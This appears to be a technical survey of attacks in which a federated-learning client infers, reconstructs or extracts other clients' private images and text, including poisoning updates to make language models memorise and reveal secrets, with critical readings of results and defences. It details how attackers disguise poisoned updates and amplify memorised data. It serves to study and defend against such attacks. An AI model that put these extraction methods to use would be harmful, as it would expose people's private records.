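A low false-positive rate matters because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might test. Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members. Without false copies, the attack would flag about 7 members and 10 non-members, so most of its flags would be wrong. With false copies, it would flag 59 members and 10 non-members. An attack with the 76.7% accuracy in the table above, if equally accurate on members and non-members, would flag 77 members but also some 2,300 non-members. An attack that scores above 70% on a balanced test may therefore be of little use for picking out individuals.

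Records that look like everyone else's lose the most privacy to this attacker, though they would have been safe from someone who only observed. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to detect, four false copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1%, which is chance, to 43%.

The attacker has to know the target before training starts, though a similar picture works almost as well as the exact one. In the main experiments, the attacker also trained 128 models of its own, some with the target and some without, to learn what confidence to expect in each case. With 16 mislabeled copies of the target, it could skip training these models and still detect 43% of members by using one fixed threshold for all records. The copies must all carry the same wrong label. At low false-positive rates, using copies with different wrong labels made the attack less effective than using no copies.

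An attacker with no particular target must contribute far more data. In a test with two equal parties, the malicious one gave all its images the same label to make the other party's images stand out. The true-positive rate across all the victim's data rose from 9% to 16%. As with the extra task, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the final model would not stop this attack.

### Client-side attacks in 2025 and 2026

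*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the mislabelling idea to federated training. The malicious client computes a gradient on target records with wrong labels and mixes in gradients from correctly labelled records, so that the result doesn't look unusual to the server. It then tests the global model on the targets. If the model still classifies one correctly, another client is probably training on that record with its true label.

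With one malicious client out of ten and plain averaging, this attack reached 89.7% accuracy on the Texas hospital records. But the attacker could see every honest client's gradient, which a client in federated averaging cannot. In a more realistic test, the attacker saw only the gradients of clients it controlled, and accuracy was 84.3%, but it controlled 10 of the 50 clients rather than one.

The paper's comparison with the older gradient-ascent attack may be more informative, because that attack needs only the global model and the target records. A single attacker among ten clients used it to raise its accuracy from 64.3% to 82.6%, a much larger gain than the four points Nasr and colleagues found on the same kind of records. One likely reason is that the passive attacker here used a crude test, counting a record as a member if the model classified it correctly, and so had more to gain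 from manipulation. Mo and colleagues also report accuracy in the best round, which a real attacker could not identify without already knowing which records were members. As in the earlier work, accuracy fell as the number of clients increased, in this case from 8 to 30 with one attacker.

In other recent attacks, the attacker is the server, even where the paper describes a broader threat, so the results don't show what a malicious client could do. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) lists a malicious client among the possible attackers, but its stated goal is to tell from the exchanged gradients whether one particular client used a record in the current round. A client that receives only an average over many others can't single out one client's contribution. In *FedMIA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues state that the attacker is the server,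 which compares the victim's update with everyone else's. The attack detected about 67% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% in a test on CIFAR-100. In *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, by Gomes, Mendes and Vilela (2025), the attacker is also a server, and it rewrites the global model before sending it out.

By contrast, the attack in *Res-MIA* (2026) needs only the final global model, which every client receives. It tests whether a record was in the training data but does not identify which client supplied it.

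Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, consider honest-but-curious clients as well as servers, and focus on attackers that save the model from many rounds and track how the loss on a record changes. They argue that existing defences often fail against these attackers because they protect only one version of the model, usually the last. In their experiments, the gap in loss between members and non-members widened markedly after about 60 rounds. They also found that when only some clients defended themselves, the protected clients' records became harder to tell from outsiders' records but easier to tell from those of unprotected clients, because the two groups of clients trained differently.

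Bai and colleagues propose that several clients protect themselves by forming a coalition. The members divide the classes among themselves in each round, so the model trains on each record less often and memorises it less. They also add noise to their updates, designed to cancel when the server combines them. This noise can hide an individual update from the server, but a client sees only the combined result, where the noise has already cancelled. Protection against a client therefore has to come from training on each record less often. The scheme also assumes that every member of the coalition is honest. That is reasonable for Bai and colleagues' example of several devices with one owner, but a hospital that distrusts its partners would have nobody to form a coalition with.

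## Reconstructing other clients' images from the global model

An attacker must already have a record to test whether it was in the training data, and needs examples of a trait to detect that trait. Gradient inversion requires neither, because the attacker searches for inputs whose update would match the one it observed. If the search succeeds, the attacker recovers the victim's actual training images, whereas the GAN in the 2017 attack could only generate images resembling a class.

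Most research on gradient inversion assumes that the attacker is the server, which receives each client's update separately. These attacks began with single images and later extended to large batches, leaks that build up over several rounds, and text, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). An attacking client has a harder task because it sees only all the clients' updates combined.

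### How an update reveals an image

Suppose a model multiplies one pixel $x$ by a weight $w$ and adds a bias $b$. Let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. By the chain rule, the gradient for $w$ is $e\,x$ and the gradient for $b$ is $e$, so anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second to get the pixel. For example, if the pixel is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.5, the gradients are 0.4 and 0.5, and their ratio is 0.8.

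Now add a second image whose pixel is 0.2, also with $e = 0.5$. The gradients add up to 0.5 and 1.0, and their ratio is 0.5, which is a blend of the two images. A real network has many more parameters, and each mixes the images in different proportions, so an attacker can sometimes separate them. It does this by trial and error. Given an observed gradient $g$, it starts with $N$ images of random noise and solves

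$$\min_{\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_N} \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \ell(w;\hat x_i,\hat y_i) - g \right\|^2 .$$

The attack computes the gradient that its current guesses $\hat x_i$ would produce, measures its distance from the observed gradient, adjusts the pixels to reduce that distance, and repeats. It either searches for the labels $\hat y_i$ in the same way or infers them beforehand.

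A server can take the gradient $g$ from one client's message, but a client has to compute it from two successive global models as $g = (w_t - w_{t+1})/\eta$. If each of $K$ clients takes one training step on all of its $M$ images, the average of their updates equals the update one client would send after one step on all $K \times M$ images. A client attacking a group of eight is therefore in the same position as a server attacking a single client with eight times as many images, and even a perfect reconstruction would not show which client each image came from.

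### An attacker that only watches

*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an honest-but-curious client can reconstruct other clients' images. The attacker takes part in two consecutive rounds, sends correct updates, and runs the search on the difference between the two rounds' global models.

When each client trained on 16 images, the attacker reconstructed recognisable images in groups of 2, 4 and 8 clients, from mixtures of up to 128 images. With 16 clients, some images were still reconstructed well, but others were distorted or unrecognisable. Quality fell steadily as the researchers added clients or gave each client more images. In larger groups, it also fell when clients made more passes over their data before sending their updates, as they usually do in federated averaging.

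Several conditions made the attack easier. The attacker knew the number of clients, the labels of the images and the learning rate. Every client held the same number of images and trained on all of them at once instead of in small batches. Knowing the exact learning rate may not be essential, since Wilson and colleagues found that a guess within a factor of ten degrades the result only gradually, so an attacker could try several values. The most restrictive condition is that each client had only 16 images. This is at least plausible in the case the researchers have in mind, where hospitals train a classifier for a rare disease together because each has few scans.

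The images in the paper look better than what the attacker extracted. The search produced 32 × 32 pixel versions of 128 × 128 originals to reduce the number of unknowns. The researchers then enlarged and cleaned the results with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, which improved a standard perceptual quality score by 20–30%. A second method produces photorealistic pictures by starting from a random image of the right class and steering it towards the rough reconstruction. Much of the detail in such a picture comes from the generator's own training data, and the attacker decides by eye when to stop, so the rough reconstructions are better evidence of a leak.

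### Making one class drown out the others

In the example with two pixels, the attacker could not separate the images because the model's error $e$ was the same on both. If the error on the first image were 50 instead of 0.5, the gradients would add up to 40.1 and 50.5, and their ratio would be 0.794, very close to the first image's pixel. An attacker who can make the model fail badly on one kind of image can recover an image of that kind from the mixture.

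Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning*, built an attack on this principle. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. It waits until the global model is nearly trained, so that honest clients' gradients are small.
2. It trains a local model that works normally on every class except a target class, where it raises the loss as far as it can. If it has no images of that class, it first extracts rough ones from the global model.
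3. It sends updates that pull the global model towards this malicious one. It mixes in normal updates to make them look like those of honest clients.
4. In every later round, it runs gradient inversion on the change in the global model. When an honest client trains on an image of the target class, that image dominates the change.

In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the poisoned global model's loss was 229 on the target class and 0.15 on the rest. A later version of the work, *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared the attack's reconstructions with those of three older attacks in a group of ten clients, each with a batch of 32 images. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, the new attack reached 0.22 to 0.47, depending on what the attacker knew. The older attacks reached at most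 0.006, even though two of them were given the labels.

But the attacker in the main experiments controlled about 20% of the clients, from 2 out of 10 to 10 out of 50. The 2025 version reports success with as few as 7.5% under one robust aggregation rule and acknowledges that a share of this size may be necessary. A single client in a group of ten makes up 10%, so the attack might still work for a lone hospital in a small consortium.

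The attacker also can't choose its victim. It has to wait until a client trains on an image of the target class. Most tests had only one such image per round, and when there were two or four, features of one image appeared in the reconstruction of another.

The attack is also easier to detect than the papers suggest. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 69.8% without the attack and between 62.0% and 70.8% with it, a difference that a server might overlook. But accuracy on the target class fell to zero, so a server that tests each class separately would notice at once. Wei and colleagues suggest that honest clients could protect themselves by watching for a sudden rise in the loss on their own data and leaving the affected images out of training. This is one of the few defences that a client can apply without trusting anyone.

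### One client that slows everybody down

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a single malicious client with an honest server. This attacker, called a "maliciously curious client", knows the model, the number of clients and the batch size, but it has no accomplices and no access to the other clients' data or updates. If the server excludes it, it may rejoin under another identity.

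The attacker first computes the combined gradient from two successive global models, as before. It then searches for images using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and expands the code back into an image. The attacker adjusts the codes instead of the pixels, so every guess is an image the autoencoder can produce. The attacker doesn't know how the server combines updates, so it tries several possibilities, such as an average, an approximate median, or a single update picked at random, and keeps the one that best fits the observed gradient.

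The autoencoder is important because many different sets of images would match the gradient equally well. With ten clients and batches of 100 images, the attacker searches for 1,000 images of 784 pixels each, or 784,000 unknown values. LeNet-5, the network in the experiments, has only about 60,000 parameters, so the gradient supplies far fewer numbers than there are unknowns. The autoencoder narrows the choice by adding information about what such images usually look like.

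After the search, the attacker sends a harmful update. The attacker can flip the sign of a normal update so that the server moves the model in the wrong direction, send random numbers, or train on images with a planted pattern and false labels. All three are meant to slow training for everybody, unlike the attack of Wei and colleagues, which singles out a class. As in the 2017 attack, each image changes the model more while the model still makes mistakes, so the updates should stay informative.

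### What the theorem proves

Yue and colleagues support this idea with an upper bound on the attacker's error in round $k$. They measure the error as RMSE, the square root of the average squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixels:

$$\text{RMSE}_k \;\le\; \min\left\{ O\!\left(\rho_0 \Delta + \rho_1 \sigma + e_0\right),\; \frac{2v}{\sqrt{d}} \right\}, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{f(w_0) - f(w_{k+1})} .$$

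Here $f$ is the loss over all clients, so $\Delta$ grows as training succeeds. The term $\sigma$ is the amount of noise that clients add for differential privacy, and $e_0$ is the largest error the attack makes on any image in the first round. The factor $\rho_0$ grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and $\rho_1$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The last expression is the largest error possible for images of $d$ pixels and overall size $v$.

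The proof compares round $k$ with the first round. It assumes that the attack reconstructs similar images from similar gradients, so the change in the gradient limits how much the error can grow. That change is limited when the loss has hardly fallen, so poisoning that keeps the loss high also keeps the upper bound on the error small.

Lowering the upper bound on the error does not necessarily lower the error itself. If poisoning lowered the bound from 0.6 to 0.4, the actual error could still rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The bound is also of little use for later rounds, because it grows with the number of rounds until it reaches the largest possible error.

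A more serious problem is that the theorem does not cover the attack. The proof assumes that all clients send honest updates and that the loss falls from round to round, but the poisoning is meant to stop the loss from falling. If sign flipping pushed the loss above its starting value, $\Delta$ would be the square root of a negative number. The theorem also covers only one local step per round, while clients in the experiments took five. Yue and colleagues rightly call the consequences for poisoning, noise and robust aggregation conjectures, and support for them has to come from the experiments.

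### Digits and clothes

The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format. Ten clients took part in every round, and each held a very uneven mix of the ten classes. The following table gives the global model's accuracy at the end of training:

| What the attacker sends | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates | 81.4% | 72.5% |
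| Random numbers | 68.5% | 56.6% |
| Updates trained on false labels and a planted pattern | 57.3% | 59.4% |
| Updates with flipped signs | 48.1% | 46.7% |

The results fit the conjecture. When the attacker sent honest updates, its reconstruction error generally rose over the rounds. All three kinds of poisoning kept the error lower, and sign flipping tended to lower it most.

Yue and colleagues' best-known figures compare their new method with an older search that does not use an autoencoder, for a passive attacker that did no poisoning. In the first round, the new method reduced the average error from 0.41 to 0.29 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.33 on Fashion-MNIST. Poisoning had a much smaller effect where the paper gives numbers. After ten rounds with the standard starting parameters, training on false labels had lowered the error from 0.291 to 0.278 on MNIST and from 0.392 to 0.388 on Fashion-MNIST.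 With two other ways of choosing the starting parameters, the reductions ranged from 4% to 11%. Sign flipping probably lowered the error more, but the better search seems to matter more than poisoning.

The sabotage also ruins a model that the attacker may want to use, and a server operator who sees accuracy stuck at 48% will know that something is wrong. In return, the attacker gets good reconstructions for longer. A passive attacker can already exploit the first rounds, when the model is untrained and inversion is easiest, without any risk. Poisoning should therefore be worthwhile mainly if clients train on different images in later rounds and the attacker wants those as well.

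It is also hard to tell what an error of 0.29 means for privacy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey picture with the average brightness of MNIST would have an error of about 0.31, lower than the older attack's 0.41, even though it shows nothing. A clearly legible digit shifted by two pixels would score badly. Yue and colleagues report that their sample images have more recognisable shapes than those from the older method, and that is more relevant than the average error. But recognisable clothes don't show that the attack could produce a recognisable image of a patient. Digits and clothes are simple and all examples of a class look alike, so an autoencoder can produce a plausible one with little information from the victim.

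The closest work from 2026 doesn't settle these doubts because it doesn't repeat the experiment. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tests reconstruction from a single client's update and from a federated average. It also tests data poisoning, but as a separate attack. *FedCVESA* (2026) does combine manipulation with data theft, using control over the shared parameters to make them store training data for later recovery. It describes most earlier inversion attacks as passive by comparison.

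### When defences made reconstruction easier

Yue and colleagues also tested defences against their attacker. They tried several robust aggregation rules, which limit or discard updates that look unusual, and local noise, which each client adds to its own update before sending it. Both sometimes helped the attacker:

| Defence | Attacker | Reconstruction compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rules | Honest updates or false labels | Easier |
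| Median | Flipped signs, Fashion-MNIST | Harder |
| DnC, which discards statistical outliers | Flipped signs | Easier in some tests |
| Strong local noise | Honest updates or false labels, first 20 rounds | Easier |
| Strong local noise | Honest updates or false labels, later rounds | Harder in some tests |
| Krum, which keeps one client's update, plus noise | False labels or flipped signs | Easier |

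The paper offers two explanations for the results under the robust rules. The main one is a conjecture that the rules keep updates informative by slowing training. The other is that they leave fewer clients in the mixture. When the attacker sent honest updates, the rules did lower the final accuracy on MNIST, from 82.0% to between 59.2% and 74.7%.

However, slower training can't explain the results for DnC against flipped signs. The defence raised accuracy from 49.5% to 58.0% on MNIST and from 45.6% to 60.9% on Fashion-MNIST, yet reconstruction could still become easier. The smaller mixture is a better explanation. It is clearest with Krum, because when the server keeps a single update, the difference between two successive global models is just that update. The attacker then sees an individual client's update, which normally only the server would see, although it doesn't know whose it is.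 This part of the finding doesn't depend on the theorem or on poisoning, and it should hold for other kinds of data. Anyone who adds a robust rule to a small federation should check how many clients' updates it typically keeps.

Combining robust rules with noise gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST with flipped signs, adding noise to the median or to DnC made reconstruction harder than the rule alone did. When the attacker only observed, it still reconstructed images better under the combinations than with no defence. The median's result against flipped signs shows that a robust rule can protect privacy when it suppresses the attack, but the server's operator would have to guess correctly which attack the server faces.

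### Why noise can help the attacker without breaking its guarantee

Clients added noise at three levels, $\sigma = 3$, 5 and 7, which correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2. Surprisingly, stronger noise went with lower reconstruction error in the first 20 rounds.

But each guarantee compares runs with and without a given image at the *same* noise level. It limits what any attacker could learn from one image but does not determine a particular attack's average error, so this attack can do better with strong noise than with weak noise even when both guarantees hold. The run without noise has no such limit, so a better attack might recover far more from it.

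The noise also changes the later models. If it slows training, the attacker inverts the gradients of a worse model, and those gradients may be easier to match. Yue and colleagues favour this explanation, but the MNIST results make it less convincing, because even the highest noise level lowered the passive case's final accuracy only from 80.9% to 77.8%.

Alternatively, the lower error may reflect typical images more than the victims' own. Each client limits the gradient of any one image to a length of 4. At the highest noise level, it then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.28 to every parameter, which over about 60,000 parameters comes to a length of nearly 70. Averaging over ten clients and five steps cancels much of this noise, but what remains is still more than twice as long as the largest gradient signal the limit allows. An attacker with an autoencoder could produce generic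 digits from such a gradient, and these can have a fairly low pixel error. Differential privacy permits this, since the attacker would produce the same digits whether or not any particular image was in the data. A useful control would be to run the attack on pure noise and measure its error.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues made the stronger claim that poisoning "can simply break the DP privacy guarantee" because it makes the target image's gradient much larger. This is wrong if honest clients apply the mechanism correctly. Each client computes its gradients on the model it received, then shrinks any that exceed the agreed length. The attacker can therefore raise the target image's contribution to that limit but not above it.

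Their own later experiment agrees with this. As Wei and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ in the 2025 version, the reconstructed image became steadily less similar to the original:

| Privacy guarantee | Similarity to the original | Model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.456 | 48.8% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.317 | 25.0% |
| $\varepsilon = 5$ | 0.239 | 19.3% |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.138 | 0.45% |

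The table shows that the noise added for differential privacy weakened the attack, but even the mildest setting halved the model's accuracy, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the model was no better than guessing. They conclude that differential privacy is ineffective because they could still make out some content at $\varepsilon = 1$, but the table supports objecting to the lost accuracy instead.

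## Extracting other clients' text from a shared language model

Gradient inversion reconstructs training data from a client's update. An attacker can use a simpler method against a language model, because the model generates text. A malicious client can give the shared model the beginning of a sentence that another client's data probably contains, such as "Her phone number is", and see how the model continues.

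### Why earlier models can reveal more than the final one

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. General patterns are enough to predict most text, but not a particular phone number, which the model must store to predict correctly. This is called memorisation, and it grows stronger the more often the model trains on the same text. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two cases in federated training: a prompt from one client's data may bring out that client's own text, or text that only another client holds.

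To measure memorisation, researchers plant made-up secrets in the training data and test how strongly the model prefers them to similar strings it has never seen. They rank a planted secret among a set $R$ of such strings and compute its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

Among 5,000 strings, a secret ranked first has an exposure of 12.3, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1.

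*Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2023) tracked exposure over a federated training run. Exposure was high after rounds that included a victim (a client with secrets), then declined until a victim took part again. After round 650 the server selected no more victims, and exposure kept falling. The final model had partly forgotten secrets that earlier models could still reproduce. A client can save those earlier models, which are unavailable to outsiders who see only the final one.

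### Finding the right rounds and amplifying the memory

Rashid and colleagues built an attack on this observation that has two main steps. The attacker first identifies the rounds in which a victim took part. The researchers found that training a model on ordinary English changed all its layers by similar amounts, while training it on data such as phone numbers and addresses concentrated the changes in a few layers near the output. The attacker therefore trains two reference models, one on ordinary text and one on ordinary text plus invented secrets, and checks which one each saved global model resembles. With a single victim, this test found 86% of the victim's rounds, and 82% of the rounds it flagged did include the victim.

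The attacker then amplifies what the model has memorized by taking a saved copy from one of those rounds and pushing the sensitive layers further in the direction secrets had already moved them. A more successful variant trains a small network to predict how these layers change when secrets are added to the training data. In a test without federation, the attack extracted 11 of 200 planted secrets from a Llama-2 model before amplification, 24 after the first method and 32 after the second.

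The attacker does all of this on its own computer. In the active version, the attacker also mixes the amplified model into the update it sends. This reinforces the global model's memorization of the victim's text, even in rounds that the victim does not join.

The attacker must know roughly what words precede a secret. That is plausible for automated emails and medical forms, which follow fixed templates. The attack still worked when the researchers reworded the prompts, but it recovered fewer secrets the further the wording moved from the original.

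### What the 71% counts

The main experiments ran for 700 rounds, and in each round the server selected 20 of the 100 clients. Rashid and colleagues planted 200 different secrets in Wikipedia text: phone numbers, credit card numbers, email addresses and postal addresses. The table shows how many the attacker recovered from Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and from two older, smaller models, GPT-2 and BERT.

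| Attack | Gemma | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client does not interfere in training | 125 | 111 | 88 |
| Client interferes | 137 | 124 | 95 |
| Client interferes and the server helps | 142 | 139 | 110 |

With the server's help, the attacker recovered 142 secrets from Gemma, which is the paper's headline figure of 71%. The server sent the attacker the victims' individual models and information about when they took part. Without that help, the attacker recovered 68.5%, so the server made little difference for Gemma.

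The attacker got three guesses per secret, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. At most 142 of the 600 guesses were therefore correct, and nothing in the model's output marks the correct ones. In one example, the first guess at a credit card number had two wrong digits and the second was right.

The researchers also planted each secret 1, 10 or 50 times and varied the number of attackers and of victims between 1 and 10. More copies and more attackers both increased the number of secrets recovered. The researchers do not say which combination produced the headline figures, so the 137 may overstate what one malicious client can do.

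A client selected at random takes part in about 140 of the 700 rounds and makes five passes over its data each time. The model therefore trains about 700 times on each copy of a secret, even if the client's files contain only one.

It is also unclear how many models the attacker sees. Under the threat model, it receives the global model in every round, but the description of the method mentions only the rounds it joins, which would be about a fifth of them. This may not matter much, since the attack still recovered many secrets with a quarter as many victim rounds.

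Planted secrets are useful as evidence because nobody can guess a random 16-digit number. Rashid and colleagues also tested 125 real secrets from the emails of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public. On these secrets, amplification without interference did hardly better than querying the right intermediate models. Interference increased the number recovered from Gemma by about 10%, and with the server's help the attacker recovered 80 of the 125.

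### Memorised details and lucky guesses

An honest-but-curious client can also query the shared model without amplifying anything. *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five clients training on Chinese court documents. The attacker prompted the model with the text that came before each personal detail in its own documents, hoping the model would continue with details from another client's documents.

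They measured success by coverage. If $S_v$ and $S_a$ are the personal details in the victim's and the attacker's data, and $S_E$ is everything the attacker extracts, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|(S_v \setminus S_a) \cap S_E|}{|S_v \setminus S_a|}.$$

The victim had 8,870 details that the attacker lacked. The attacker submitted about 71,000 prompts, 15 times each, to the model Qwen1-8B and obtained 2,034 of these details (22.9%). The paper's headline coverage of 56.6% also required all shortened versions of the prompts, about 3 million in total. For that figure, the attacker also trained its own copy of the model to complete such prompts, but this added only 33 details.

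This amounts to 45 million outputs, and about one in 9,000 produced a new detail. An output counted as a success if it began with any of the victim's details, even if the prompt was about someone else, so a date of birth counted even though the attacker had not learned whose it was. Names, addresses and birthdays were the most common successes, and a model that produces millions of plausible names and dates will match many real ones by chance.

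Hu and colleagues ran the same attack on the original Qwen model, before any federated training. With the large set of prompts, it produced 4,919 of the victim's details, 95% of the 5,165 produced by the federated model. For a second model, Baichuan2, the smaller set of prompts produced 2,566 details before federated training and 2,568 after. The original models' training data may have included these public documents, or the matches may have been guesses, but in either case federated training did not leak the details that the original models produced.

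The federated Qwen model produced 554 details that the original model did not, which the researchers cite as proof of memorisation. But the original model also produced 308 that the federated one did not, which suggests that chance plays a large part. When the researchers replaced the personal details in the training data with asterisks, the attack with the smaller set of prompts still recovered 2,017 details, almost as many as before.

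Two models that had not been trained on Chinese legal text reached 23% and 26% coverage after one round of federated training. Earlier exposure to the documents is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models could still be guessing, because one round may be enough to learn what Chinese names and dates look like. A better control would be a list of details from similar documents that no client held. If the attack "recovered" a fifth of those as well, the coverage would be weak evidence of a privacy leak.

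A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers gave models the real beginnings of training texts and measured how closely the continuations matched the originals. Federated models matched less closely than a model trained on the pooled data, but more closely than an untrained one. Federated training therefore causes some memorisation, although the 56.6% figure is not a measure of it.

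### Larger models and a single pass over the data

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, studied a setting with much less repetition, in which four clients trained Llama models on Enron emails for 60 rounds and used each email only once. The attacker supplied the first 80% of an email and asked the model for the rest. In the last ten rounds, 1.0% of the 1-billion-parameter model's completions were almost word for word, compared with 1.2% for the 3-billion, 1.5% for the 8-billion and 2.0% for the 13-billion model.

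The trend with size is statistically significant when measured by the average similarity of the completions, but the largest model came from an older Llama generation, so size was not the only difference. Far less text could be extracted after training on each text once than after the hundreds of passes in the experiments of Rashid and colleagues, although the two studies also differ in their models and measures.

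Intermediate models helped the attacker here too. When the attacker favoured words whose probability had risen between two successive global models, leakage from the 8-billion-parameter model increased by 13.4%. Comparing successive models can reveal what the model has just learned from the clients, even where that is not yet its most probable output.

Guo and colleagues also checked by hand how many names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and links were right in the best 30% of completions. The 8-billion-parameter model got 44 of 118 right after 60 rounds, compared with 14 of 84 after three. The result after three rounds suggests that some details were easy to infer, perhaps because people named at the end of an email often appear in its opening too.

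### Making the wrong answers unlikely

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for active manipulation. The attacker knows the form of a record, such as a named person's US Social Security number, but not the number itself. It trains its local model to make random wrong numbers unlikely after that person's name, while the victim's ordinary training makes the true number likely. As a result, the global model memorises the true number instead of learning only roughly what such numbers look like.

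The gradient-ascent attack of Nasr and colleagues works on a similar principle, but its attacker needs to have the target record already.

In the federated test, one malicious client among ten targeted 100 secrets that other clients held. The researchers counted the secrets to which the final model gave a probability above 50%, high enough for an attacker to find them within a few tries. Across nine language models, manipulation raised the share of such secrets from 0–7% to 83–100%. The models' scores on standard reasoning tests mostly changed little, so a server that checked only those scores would probably miss the attack.

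These gains are much larger than the 12 extra secrets that interference extracted on Gemma. One reason is that Rashid and colleagues compared interference with a strong passive attacker, which saved intermediate models and amplified them, while Al Mamun and colleagues compared their attack with ordinary querying. Al Mamun and colleagues did not test whether saved intermediate models would have revealed many of the same secrets without manipulation. Their setting also favoured memorisation, because the model trained on each secret about 800 times, over 80 rounds of ten passes each. Manipulation thus seems to add most when a model trains on a secret often enough to memorise it but ordinary queries do not reveal it.

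A related attack does not require the attacker to control an update. When the attacker only contributed crafted text to a central training set, between 54% and 100% of the secrets passed the same threshold. Moving training from clients to a trusted server would therefore not be enough to stop this kind of manipulation.

### Recovering sentences from the combined update

A malicious client may be able to recover other clients' text even if the model hasn't memorised it. The attack in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) recovers sentences from the difference between two successive global models, as the image attacks do. Earlier methods for text assumed a server that sees each client's update separately. The best of them failed once the number of tokens reached the model's width, the number of values it uses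 to represent each token.

The new attack repeats a cycle:

1. It lists the words in the other clients' batches from the embedding layer, as Melis and colleagues did.
2. It combines those words into candidate sentences, guided by the update and by what the model considers fluent.
3. It computes the gradient of each candidate and keeps those whose gradients are consistently present in the combined update.
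4. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has found, which makes the remaining ones easier to see.

In a test on film reviews, four other clients each contributed 32 short sentences. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 exactly, with no false ones. The first pass found 51, and the repeated subtraction found another 49. The batch's 2,048 tokens were well beyond the old limit for a model with a width of 768.

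The attacker in this work is honest-but-curious and needs only one round. But, as with images, recovery falls towards zero as the group or the batches grow. Long sentences are also harder to recover. On Enron emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong.

The attack is fully effective only on models that run two parts of each layer in parallel, which excludes the Llama family and GPT-2. It also assumes that clients update the whole model. Many federations use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them. In its usual form, LoRA leaves the embedding layer unchanged, so the attack's first step would have no embedding update to read.

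### Which defences reduced the leak

Rashid and colleagues tested defences against their attack on the 125 Enron secrets. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Defence | Secrets recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 62.4 |
| Encrypted aggregation | 64 | 67.3 |
| Noise, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 46 | 74.8 |
| Scrubbing | 41 | 55.3 |
| Dampening "privacy neurons" | 38 | 68.3 |
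| Noise, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 29 | 87.7 |
| Scrubbing and noise, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 29 | 78.2 |
| Scrubbing and dampening | 29 | 69.5 |

Encrypting the updates gave almost no protection, because the attacker reads the global model. In scrubbing, clients search their text for patterns such as phone numbers and delete the matches before training. It was the only defence that did not make the model worse, but the patterns caught the sensitive parts of only 47% of the sequences. Dampening weakens the parts of the network that contribute most to reproducing private text. Combined with scrubbing, it protected text as well as the strongest noise did and harmed the model much less. Rashid and colleagues also recommend removing duplicate texts, which follows from their finding that repetition increases memorisation.

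The 29 secrets recovered at $\varepsilon = 2$ need an explanation, because at that privacy level, training on a record can make its recovery at most about 7.4 times as likely. An attacker with almost no chance of guessing a phone number should still have almost no chance after the model trains on it.

Duplicates are one possible reason, since more than half of the Enron secrets occurred at least twice and record-level privacy protects one copy at a time. The guarantee may also cover only part of the training run. Or the model may have learned some of these public emails before federated training, which the paper doesn't check because none of its baselines involves querying the model at that stage.

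Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off between privacy and learning. Noise and a penalty for moving far from the original model each reduced leakage but made the models fit the data less well. With LoRA, the two smaller models leaked little but also learned little, and the 13-billion-parameter model still leaked. A model already trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful output also leaked, but less than the version without that training.

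Noise also stopped Al Mamun and colleagues' model from writing out the secret. They claim to have bypassed differential privacy with a second method, which ranks candidate numbers by how much the loss rises when a few digits change. In their test on a single secret, without federation, the true number ranked first only when the noise was so weak that the reported $\varepsilon$ was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to bypass. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the true number was among the top 100 candidates but scored below the average decoy, so the list was probably short and the ranking worthless. The noise also made the model worse, with a loss of 4.8 at $\varepsilon = 10$ compared with 0.7 under the weakest noise.

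Every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried stopped the sentence-recovery attack from recovering any sentence exactly, while limiting the size of gradients had no effect. However, an attacker might still learn something from fragments, which a count of exact sentences doesn't include.

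## Replacing the shared model with a single crafted update

The attacks described so far exposed honest clients' private images or text. A malicious client can also use its update to change what the global model does. It can do this without leaking any private data, as long as the server averages updates, and the harm reaches everyone who later uses the model.

### One client can choose the average

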